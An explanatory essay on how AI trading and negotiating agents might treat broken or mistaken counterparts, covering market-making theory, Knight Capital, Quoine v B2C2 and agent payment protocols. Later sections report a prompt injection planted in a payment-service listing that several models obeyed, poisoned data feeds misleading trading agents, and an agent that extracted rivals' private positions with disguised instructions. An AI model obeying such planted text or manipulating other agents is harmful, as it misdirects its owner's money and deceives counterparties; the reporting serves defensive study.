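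A direct test could use the same kind of market. Researchers could replace 5 percent of the sellers with programs that fail in a specified way, such as confirming an order for the wrong item, and record the customers' payoffs from sound and broken sellers separately. If an agent averages G with sound sellers and B with broken ones, and meets a broken one with probability q, its overall average is

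$$(1-q)\,G + q\,B.$$

A designer could then calculate the result for other values of q, as long as the agent doesn't change its behavior when faults become more common. If it does, the researchers would have to repeat the test at each value of q.

The test would also have to be large. With 5 percent of sellers broken, 1,000 purchases would include only about 50 from broken sellers. If the agent handled half of those badly, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 36 to 64 percent. Researchers could narrow the interval without adding purchases by making more of the sellers broken, but an agent that constantly meets faults may become more careful than it would be in a real market. There is more evidence on mistaken prices, because stock exchanges have dealt with them for decades.

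## How should a trading agent treat a price that may be a mistake?

A trading agent should be wary of a surprisingly good price. The other side may have a fault that the agent can profit from, but it may also know something the agent doesn't, or the agent's own data may be wrong. Dealers in financial markets protect themselves by setting prices that break even on average across all their customers, so they don't have to work out which customers know more than they do. Deliberately profiting from an obvious mistake is risky because an exchange or a court may undo the trade.

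### A bargain or a trap

Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, so it is worth 50 on average. Someone offers to sell it to the agent for 30. If the seller is a broken program that quotes prices at random, the asset is still worth 50 on average, and the agent gains 20 by buying. If the seller has learned that the asset is worthless, the agent loses 30. Let b be the probability that the seller is broken. Buying pays only if

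$$20b > 30(1-b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b > 0.6.$$

In a negotiated marketplace, the agent could ask why the price is so low, but on an exchange it usually sees only a price and a quantity. It faces what economists call adverse selection, where the people most eager to make or accept an offer tend to be those who know it is bad for the other side.

### How a dealer hedges

A dealer, or market maker, offers to buy an asset at one price, the bid, and to sell it at a higher price, the ask. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, show that adverse selection alone can explain the spread between them. The spread exists even if trading costs the dealer nothing and competition has driven the dealer's expected profit to zero.

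In a simple version of their model, a share μ of customers know whether the asset is worth 0 or 100, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth 100, the next customer buys with probability μ + (1 − μ)/2, or (1 + μ)/2. If it is worth 0, only an uninformed customer would buy, which happens with probability (1 − μ)/2. A purchase therefore raises the probability that the asset is worth 100 from one half to (1 + μ)/2. To break even, the dealer must charge what the asset is worth on average when a customer wants to buy it. The same reasoning applies to sales, so

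$$\text{ask} = 50(1+\mu), \qquad \text{bid} = 50(1-\mu).$$

When μ is 0.2, the dealer hedges with a spread, asking 60 and bidding 40. On average, one buyer in five is informed and costs the dealer 40. The four uninformed buyers each pay 10 more than the asset's average value, which covers that loss.

If every customer were informed, the dealer would have to bid 0 and ask 100, and there would be no trade because nobody could gain by accepting. The market can also fail when some customers are uninformed. Suppose the uninformed won't pay more than 70 or accept less than 30. Once μ exceeds 0.4, they leave, and only the informed remain. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way, since there are no trades to reveal it.

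Broken programs can help a dealer. If they doubled the number of orders by buying and selling at random, μ would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the dealer could narrow its quotes to 45 and 55. But the dealer has to estimate μ well, because quoting 45 and 55 when μ was really 0.2 would lose it an average of 5 per trade.

The dealer also revises its prices after every trade. With μ at 0.2, one purchase raises its estimate of the asset's value to 60, and it then bids 50 and asks about 69. By the fifth straight purchase, it asks 88. If an informed trader made all five purchases, the dealer loses about 122, compared with 200 if it had kept asking 60. If a broken program made them regardless of the asset's value, the dealer gains about 128 on average. Raising the price is the right response in both cases, so the dealer doesn't need to know which kind of buyer it has.

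### Knight Capital's broken program

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault came from old code called Power Peg, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and didn't retest the code. Shortly before August 1, a technician installed new software on only seven of the eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once turned on Power Peg, so on the eighth server, that setting turned on the old code, which could no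 longer tell when an order was complete.

That server turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them.

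Other traders must have gained most of what Knight lost. But Knight's average loss was only about $115 per trade, and few traders could have known they were dealing with a broken program. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A dealer that raised its ask as purchases kept arriving could have profited without diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that some bystanders got better prices than they would have without Knight's trades, and others got worse ones.

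Most of the trades stood, as exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30 percent from the opening. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but exceeding it didn't stop the orders. The firm paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

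### Ten bitcoin for one ether

An absurd price can also appear when both sides' trading programs work as designed. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerns 13 trades on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine operated. Quoine also did about 98 percent of the market making there, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which then stopped posting new orders to trade bitcoin for ether. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

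By April 19, so few orders were left that the exchange's software miscalculated the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether. It treated them as unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best available price.

B2C2, a trading firm, normally based its quotes on the 20 best orders on the exchange. When there were too few, its program used a fallback price that its director, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance at 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. With hardly anyone else selling, B2C2 sold the two customers about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. One of them had supposedly spent 3,000 bitcoin but had only about 13.5 in its account. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

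B2C2's fallback price resembled an extremely wide spread. Its program had no way to estimate ether's value from an empty order book, so selling near the last normal price might have meant selling for too little. The trial judge accepted that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

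Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". The company had also posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that customers had no notice that this was a new term of their contracts.

Quoine's main defense was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. These tests were hard to apply because no human on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

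Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so it could do only what Boonen had written it to do. The judges asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Boonen hadn't foreseen the chain of failures and didn't know about Quoine's fault, so the trades stood. The majority also thought the customers' mistake was about whether the exchange was working properly, which wasn't a term of their contracts with B2C2.

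Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 itself had thought there was an error, and emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that B2C2 shouldn't keep a windfall it had immediately recognized as the result of an error, when giving it back would have harmed nobody else. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't bargained for a right to review the results.

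The majority's rule makes trades more certain, but it puts a designer who never considers why somebody might accept an extreme price in a safer legal position than one who does. Mance's rule avoids this problem, though it would leave more extreme trades open to dispute.

Neither approach settles how to treat a language-model agent, whose behavior its programmer can't fully predict. Such an agent may write in its log, just before it trades, that the price must be a mistake. If its owner reads the log and lets it continue, that knowledge would probably count against the owner under the majority's test. The trial judge expected the law to develop as courts heard cases about such systems.

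### What possible cancellation does to a bargain

Stock exchanges often have rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. Typically, the exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, such as the last sale before it, and can cancel the trade if the difference exceeds a set percentage. This avoids arguments about whether anyone knew the price was a mistake.

The chance of cancellation makes the offer at 30 less attractive. Suppose a mistaken seller gets the trade undone with probability c, while an informed seller, who is happy with the trade, never asks. The agent should then buy only if

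$$20b(1-c) > 30(1-b).$$

| Chance that a mistaken trade is undone | How sure the agent must be that the seller is broken |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 94% |

A rule based only on price works differently, because it can also cancel trades that would have lost the agent money. If an exchange cancels every trade more than 10 percent from a reference price of 50, the agent can keep the asset only if it pays at least 45. It then gains at most 5 if the seller is broken and loses at least 45 if the seller knows the asset is worthless, so it has to be at least 90 percent sure the price is a mistake. The agent can profit only from small mistakes, which are also the hardest to recognize.

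Reselling quickly adds another risk. If the agent buys at 30, resells at 50 and the exchange then cancels the original purchase, the agent may have to buy a replacement at whatever the price is by then. B2C2's program had already resold almost a third of its bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. An agent can avoid this risk by waiting to resell until the cancellation deadline has passed, although the price may move while it waits. Cancellation rules also protect the agent when it makes the mistake, so its owner may prefer an exchange that has them.

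### Training a dealer against a hostile market

The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model knows how many customers are informed, but real dealers don't, so some researchers train automated dealers to withstand conditions they can't predict. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) started from a standard model of a single dealer and added an adversary that chooses market conditions to hurt the dealer. The two learn by playing a zero-sum game against each other. The adversary represents traders who want to profit at the dealer's expense.

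The dealer learned to avoid risk, although Spooner and Savani hadn't imposed limits or penalties to make it do so. It also outperformed two conventionally trained dealers in tests with and without the adversary. Hedging often reduces an agent's performance when its counterparts are sound, so the gain without an adversary is notable. One possible reason is that a dealer that avoids large holdings also loses less in ordinary price swings.

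The later *Robust Market Making* (2025) studies dealers that can decline to quote, which could help when so many customers are informed that no spread would break even. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) makes the market more realistic by adding orders that arrive in bursts and trades that move the price. It counts one method as more robust than another only if the average result in the worst tenth of cases improves and there is no sign that the dealer achieved this by betting more heavily on the price moving one way. The second condition helps rule out dealers that looked safe only because the market happened to move in their favor.

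The adversary can use only the dangers that the designer included in the simulation, so a dealer trained this way may be unprepared for an exchange whose order book slowly empties because of a forgotten password.

### Language-model traders with false information

A strange price may come from a fault in the agent's own data. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave language-model agents $5,000 each to trade about 100 large US stocks, using price records from one October. In one test, a corrupted data feed showed Microsoft falling 61 percent to $200 and Apple falling 60 percent to $100. The agent treated the falls as discounts and spent 78 percent of its cash on the two stocks. When the feed showed a recovery the next day, it sold everything. A day later, it wrongly counted the Apple shares among its holdings.

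A real fall of that size would have been one of the biggest financial stories of the year, so a faulty feed was a much more likely explanation. Checking a second source would have helped only if it was independent, because Yan and colleagues had falsified the news as well as the prices.

They also corrupted other inputs. The table compares the month's returns with and without each fault for agents that chose their own tools and agents that followed a fixed procedure.

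| Fault | Flexible agent | Fixed-procedure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with key signals reversed | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Invented trades in the agent's records | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| False report of current holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

In the last test, the fixed-procedure agent was still shown shares it had already sold, so it kept selling them while the market rose. The flexible agent was told it held none of a stock, so it kept buying more. Its return went up only because the stock did, which shows that a profitable month can hide a serious fault. A simple protection is to have ordinary code check the holdings shown to the agent against the broker's records before each order.

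*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) objects that the attacks in *TradeTrap* require access to the agent's internal tools. That makes them harder for an outsider to carry out, but a software bug could produce the same false data. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) studies false information that enters through ordinary sources, such as news and social media, in teams where analyst agents summarize the evidence and a coordinator combines their views. If several analysts have read the same false story, the coordinator could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

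The same problem can affect a whole market. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed three recent language models a fake headline, and all three sold their entire holding of the stock. They did the same after reading a fake press release that had cut Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Selling might be sensible for one agent that can act before everyone else, but not for hundreds that react to the same story at once. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved like these models, a single fake headline caused a crash in every run. A dealer in such a market would see 400 sellers and might conclude that many were informed, when all had relied on one false report.

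Agents can also make a crash worse without any false news. When 400 agents in the simulation sold because prices were falling, a crash the size of the 2010 US market crash deepened from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Combining automatic halts that didn't wait for the language model with hard loss limits outside it removed both effects. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found no such halt.

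## How should a designer set an agent's level of caution?

A designer's choice among workable policies depends on how much the agent would earn from sound counterparts and lose to broken ones under each policy, and on how common broken ones are. The last of these is the hardest to estimate, so it often makes more sense to limit the damage a broken counterpart can do than to have the agent bargain more timidly.

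### A choice between two policies

Suppose a firm policy earns 10 from a sound counterpart and loses 50 to a broken one, perhaps because the agent pays in advance for goods that never arrive. A cautious policy earns 6 from a sound counterpart and loses 5 to a broken one. Assume for now that the owner needs the deal, so the agent can't decline it. If q is the probability that the counterpart is broken, the expected payoffs are

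$$\text{firm: } 10(1-q)-50q = 10-60q, \qquad \text{cautious: } 6(1-q)-5q = 6-11q.$$

They are equal when 49q = 4, or q ≈ 8.2 percent. The agent should be firm below that point and cautious above it.

A small error in q does little harm here. A firm agent earns 0.41 less per deal than a cautious one if q is really 9 percent, and 5.8 less if q is 20 percent. In Chicken, a small change in q near the threshold mattered much more, because a rational driver took advantage of the agent's caution.

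An agent that meets no faults can justify being firm fairly soon. If the designer starts by treating every value of q, the chance that a counterpart is broken, as equally likely, the estimate of q after n clean deals is 1/(n + 2). It falls below 8.2 percent after 11 deals. Showing with 95 percent confidence that q is below 8.2 percent would take 36 clean deals, and an agent that stayed cautious for the extra 25 could give up as much as 100.

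The same figures give the value of checking a counterpart first. At q = 5 percent, the firm policy earns 7 on average. An agent that always knew which kind of counterpart it faced would be firm with sound ones and cautious with broken ones, and would earn

$$0.95\times 10-0.05\times 5 = 9.25.$$

A perfect check is therefore worth at most 2.25 per deal. A check that catches 80 percent of broken counterparts and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones is worth 1.42. Checking is most valuable when q is at the switching point, where a perfect check is worth 3.67.

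### Four rules for choosing

A designer can also use a rule other than maximizing expected value. Maximin would always pick the cautious policy, whose worst-case payoff, or safety value, is −5. Being firm with a broken counterpart loses 45 more than that, so if the designer allows an average extra loss of 9 per deal, the agent can be firm in one deal out of five.

Minimax regret means minimizing the agent's worst expected regret, where regret is how much less the agent earns than the better policy would have earned against the same counterpart. Regret is 4 for being cautious with a sound counterpart and 45 for being firm with a broken one. If the agent is firm with probability f, its expected regret is 4(1 − f) with a sound counterpart and 45f with a broken one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at f = 4/49, so the agent should be firm about 8.2 percent of the time. This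 matches the switching point because both balance the same two regrets.

The table shows average payoffs per deal for different true values of q.

| Rule | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, correct estimate of q | 9.40 | 7.00 | 3.80 |
| Expected value, q estimated at 5% | 9.40 | 7.00 | −2.00 |
| Loss budget of 9 | 6.59 | 5.76 | 2.64 |
| Minimax regret | 6.18 | 5.58 | 3.33 |
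| Maximin | 5.89 | 5.45 | 3.80 |

Maximizing expected value earns the most as long as the estimate of q is on the same side of 8.2 percent as the true value. It requires all four payoffs as well as q, and it fails when a market changes and the designer keeps using the old estimate. It can also lead the agent to take a gamble that the owner can't afford to lose.

Minimax regret needs the payoffs but not q. This is useful in a new market but wasteful later, because the agent will still be cautious 92 percent of the time after a thousand clean deals. The answer can also depend on options that the agent never uses. Suppose the designer adds a reckless policy that earns 14 from a sound counterpart and loses 500 to a broken one. The agent never chooses it, but adding it raises the other policies' regret against sound counterparts, and the firm policy's share doubles to 16 percent.

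To set a loss budget, the designer needs to know the worst cases and how much the owner can bear to lose. Li and Huang's poker program could check its budget exactly before using each new strategy, but a negotiating agent rarely can. Small budgets also add up, so an allowance of 9 per deal comes to 900 over a hundred deals. The allowance limits only the expected loss, so any one deal can still lose 50.

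Maximin requires only each policy's worst-case payoff. It makes sense when broken counterparts are common or the owner couldn't survive a large loss. But if the agent can also decline the deal for a payoff of 0, it will always decline under maximin, even though the cautious policy would earn 5.45 on average at q = 5 percent.

For most commercial agents, the best approach is probably to maximize expected value with a hard limit on total losses. The estimate of q keeps the agent from being needlessly cautious, and the limit stops it if the estimate is badly wrong.

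### When counterparts learn the policy

The calculation treats the payoffs as fixed, but sound counterparts may demand more once they learn that an agent gives way easily. Suppose q is 10 percent. The cautious policy earns 4.9 on average and the firm one earns 4, so a short trial would favor caution. If sound counterparts then learn to demand more, and the cautious policy earns only 3 from each of them, its average falls to 2.2. The switching point rises to 13.5 percent, which is above q, so the firm policy would have been the better choice.

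Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an accommodating agent that ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. Employees goaded it into selling them products, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The agent wasn't following a calculated policy of caution, but its customers learned that pressure worked and kept applying it.

Firmness can change the payoffs too. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes an entrant in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition who told their agent that only winning mattered. Opposing agents routinely walked away from it. If a firm agent gets nothing when a sound counterpart walks away, then at q = 5 percent the firm policy loses its advantage once more than 16 percent of sound counterparts do so.

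A designer should measure payoffs after counterparts have had time to adapt. The form of caution also matters, because accepting worse prices gives every counterpart a reason to push for better terms, while insisting on receiving goods before paying gives a sound seller nothing extra to gain.

### A hundred deals with the same fault

Suppose the agent makes a hundred deals under the firm policy, and each counterpart has a 5 percent chance of being broken. The expected total is 700 whether or not the faults are independent. If they are independent, the agent will almost always finish between 400 and 940, and its chance of losing money overall is about one in 100,000.

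Suppose all the counterparts run the same model, and there is a 5 percent chance that the model is broken. Without the cautious policy, the agent earns 1,000 if the model works and loses 5,000 if it is broken. With it, the agent earns 600 or loses 500. An owner with reserves of 1,000 couldn't cover the larger loss, so they should probably choose caution and accept an expected total of 545 instead of 700, even though q is below the switching point.

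Dealing with a wider range of models makes losses smaller but more frequent. If the hundred counterparts were split evenly among four models with independent faults, the chance of at least one fault would rise to 19 percent, but a single fault would leave the agent down only 500.

Making deals one after another also helps. An agent that stopped after three broken deals in a row would lose at most 150 to a fault the counterparts had shared from the start. If the faults were independent, this rule would stop the agent unnecessarily in only about 1 percent of runs of a hundred deals. The rule works only if the agent can see that one deal has failed before it makes the next, so it doesn't protect an agent that opens all hundred at once.

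A long clean record with copies of one model is weaker evidence than the estimate of 1/(n + 2) implies. That estimate assumes that each deal is an independent test, but one update can break every copy at once. A hundred clean deals may be little better than one as evidence that the next version will work.

Sound agents may also cause trouble if they share small habits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in single agents could compound into failures of a whole system. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) expects a large economy of AI agents to emerge with few barriers between it and the human one, and lists systemic economic risk among the dangers. Neither paper estimates how often counterparts built on the same model fail together, which a designer would want to know when setting an agent's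 level of caution.

### Safeguards outside the strategy

Some protections work whichever policy the agent follows, because they reduce the losses a broken counterpart can cause. If a spending limit cuts the largest loss under the firm policy from 50 to 20 without reducing its gains, the switching point rises from 8.2 to 21 percent. The agent can then be firm in far more markets, and the designer needs a much less precise estimate of q. The limit has to stop the agent automatically, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not do.

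A reservation price, the worst price the agent may accept, blocks deals that are clearly bad from the price alone. Ordinary code should enforce it, since language models sometimes accept losses that their instructions forbid. It doesn't protect against a seller that agrees to a fair price and then ships the wrong item.

Waiting for rival offers lets the agent learn the normal price, but always taking the cheapest can make it more likely to choose a broken seller. Suppose 5 percent of sellers are broken and quote absurdly low prices for goods they won't deliver. An agent that takes the cheapest of ten offers will choose a broken seller about 40 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if it picks one at random. The agent should instead compare each offer with the middle of the range and check any that are far below it.

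Delayed settlement, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, protects against sellers that fail to deliver. If the agent could recover 30 of the 50 it would otherwise lose, the switching point would rise as much as it does with the spending limit. However, the seller has to wait for its money and may charge more.

An identity check identifies the counterpart's owner, who can then be held to account if something goes wrong. It doesn't show whether the counterpart works, because a broken program run by an honest company will also pass.

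The agent can also refer a deal to a person. Suppose a reviewer always recognizes a broken counterpart but costs 1 per deal. At q = 5 percent, reviewing every deal would add 1.25 to the firm policy's average payoff. Reviewing only the deals flagged by the imperfect check described above would add 1.67, because the reviewer would see fewer than one deal in seven. Referring fewer deals also helps because Anthropic finds that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. In its coding product, users can instead approve a whole plan before the agent starts. A negotiation plan could set a price range and list acceptable sellers.

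### What payment protocols check

Communication standards don't supply most of these safeguards. More than 150 organizations have adopted A2A, a protocol that lets agents find one another and exchange messages. As Albayaydh and Zhao point out, A2A doesn't check whether the agents' agreement is efficient or fair, or whether one agent has manipulated the other.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses three signed records, called mandates, for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. An auditor can follow them from the user's request to the final charge. If the software checks the mandates properly, the auditor can use them to show that a purchase went beyond what the user authorized.

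*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) shows how such checks can fail. Louck found 14 weaknesses in AP2's sample code, 11 in a platform called CoralOS and 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents. Most of them don't depend on which AI model the agent uses. For example, when CoralOS hires an agent from another server, it requests the payment address from that server and accepts whatever address comes back. The platform's ordinary code handles this step, so a smarter model wouldn't help.

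In AP2, a payment token meant for one use could be spent twice if two requests arrived at almost the same moment. Louck tested this kind of flaw with two server processes. The double payment went through in 30 percent of trials when the gap between checking the token and marking it as used was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57 percent when it was 2 milliseconds. Three of the 14 AP2 weaknesses come from the protocol's specification, which doesn't enforce limits on who may receive the money, among other things. Three others appear only in the Python version of the sample code.

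Louck also planted a false instruction in the marketplace description of a payment service, telling agents to send payments to an attacker's address. In 1,440 trials with eight models, the results did depend on the model. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral followed the instruction at least 99 percent of the time, GPT-4o followed it 68 percent of the time, and two Claude models and Gemini Pro never did.

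These results don't measure how often real payments are misdirected. Louck established all but one of the AP2 findings by analyzing the code, not by attacking a running system, and many of the attacks require control of a marketplace or another server. They also assume the platforms' default settings, which let an agent pay anyone. A list of approved payees would be an additional defense. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* that Louck notified all three vendors on July 6, 2026.

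Louck's defense is a program that sits between agents and commercial services. It checks that marketplace listings carry valid signatures, ties payment addresses to verified owners, and allows only one payment at a time to draw on a budget. In tests, for four of the five classes of model-independent weakness, it stopped the attacks it covered, and it blocked none of 10,000 legitimate requests. It can't protect traffic that doesn't pass through it, and the signature check works only if marketplaces sign their listings. Even a perfect version wouldn't protect the agent from a properly identified seller that delivers the wrong goods.

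### Should an agent profit from a broken counterpart?

A designer who has limited the losses that broken counterparts can cause must also decide how much the agent may profit from them. The case for letting it profit is that it works for a client who can't watch every deal and needs to know that the agent isn't giving money away to strangers. Human agents have similar duties. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, notes that the researchers behind Anthropic's book-trading experiment pointed to US stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price. An agent also can't easily tell a faulty price from a clearance sale, and losses give the owner of a faulty program a reason to fix it.

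One argument for restraint is that profiting from a counterpart's mistake usually creates no value. If a seller's program misplaces a decimal point, the buyer gains only what the seller loses. A client who is as likely to lose from such mistakes as to profit from them gains nothing on average when agents exploit them, but still has to pay for protection. This argument is weaker for clients with the best agents, who can expect to win more often than they lose. According to Colliander, Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that strong models could give skilled representation to people who could never afford it, but could also widen the gap in bargaining power if mainly the best-resourced people have them.

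An agent's speed strengthens the case for restraint. A person who notices a mispriced laptop may buy one, but an agent could buy the entire stock before anyone at the shop catches the mistake.

Contract law treats slips differently from poor judgment. A seller who misjudges what an item is worth is usually bound by the price. But if the seller states the wrong price by mistake and the buyer knows it, the buyer often can't enforce the deal. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when both sides had been discussing prices per piece, which cut the price to about a third. The court held that the buyer must have realized the mistake and couldn't enforce the deal. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, a party can generally get out of a contract over a serious mistake if the other side had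 reason to know of it. Such tests are much harder to apply when programs make the trade, as *Quoine v B2C2* shows.

Causing a fault is also worse than coming across one. In the competition that PYMNTS describes, an agent called Inject+Voss did well by tricking opposing agents into revealing their private positions with disguised instructions. The argument that a careless owner should bear the loss is much less convincing when the other side's agent caused the failure on purpose.

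In ordinary trading, a restrained agent may do nearly as well for its client as a ruthless one. In the book-trading experiment, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also care whether everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from the company's cheapest model to the stronger Opus raised the score by six times as much. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners ranked lower so that everyone would get one. But none of the counterparts was deliberately broken, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would give up by refusing to exploit an obvious fault.

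In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers push for a client while respecting a fair outcome. According to Colliander, the company was also considering how often an agent should check with its client, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment. In its April report on Project Deal, Anthropic wrote that policy and legal frameworks for models that make deals on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

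The company has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and rules. It could settle in advance how the agent should treat apparent mistakes. The user might allow hard bargaining, forbid tricks that make the other agent malfunction, and require the agent to ask for confirmation of any price far outside the normal range. The agent will lose some bargains by asking, but those are the ones a court or an exchange is most likely to reverse.
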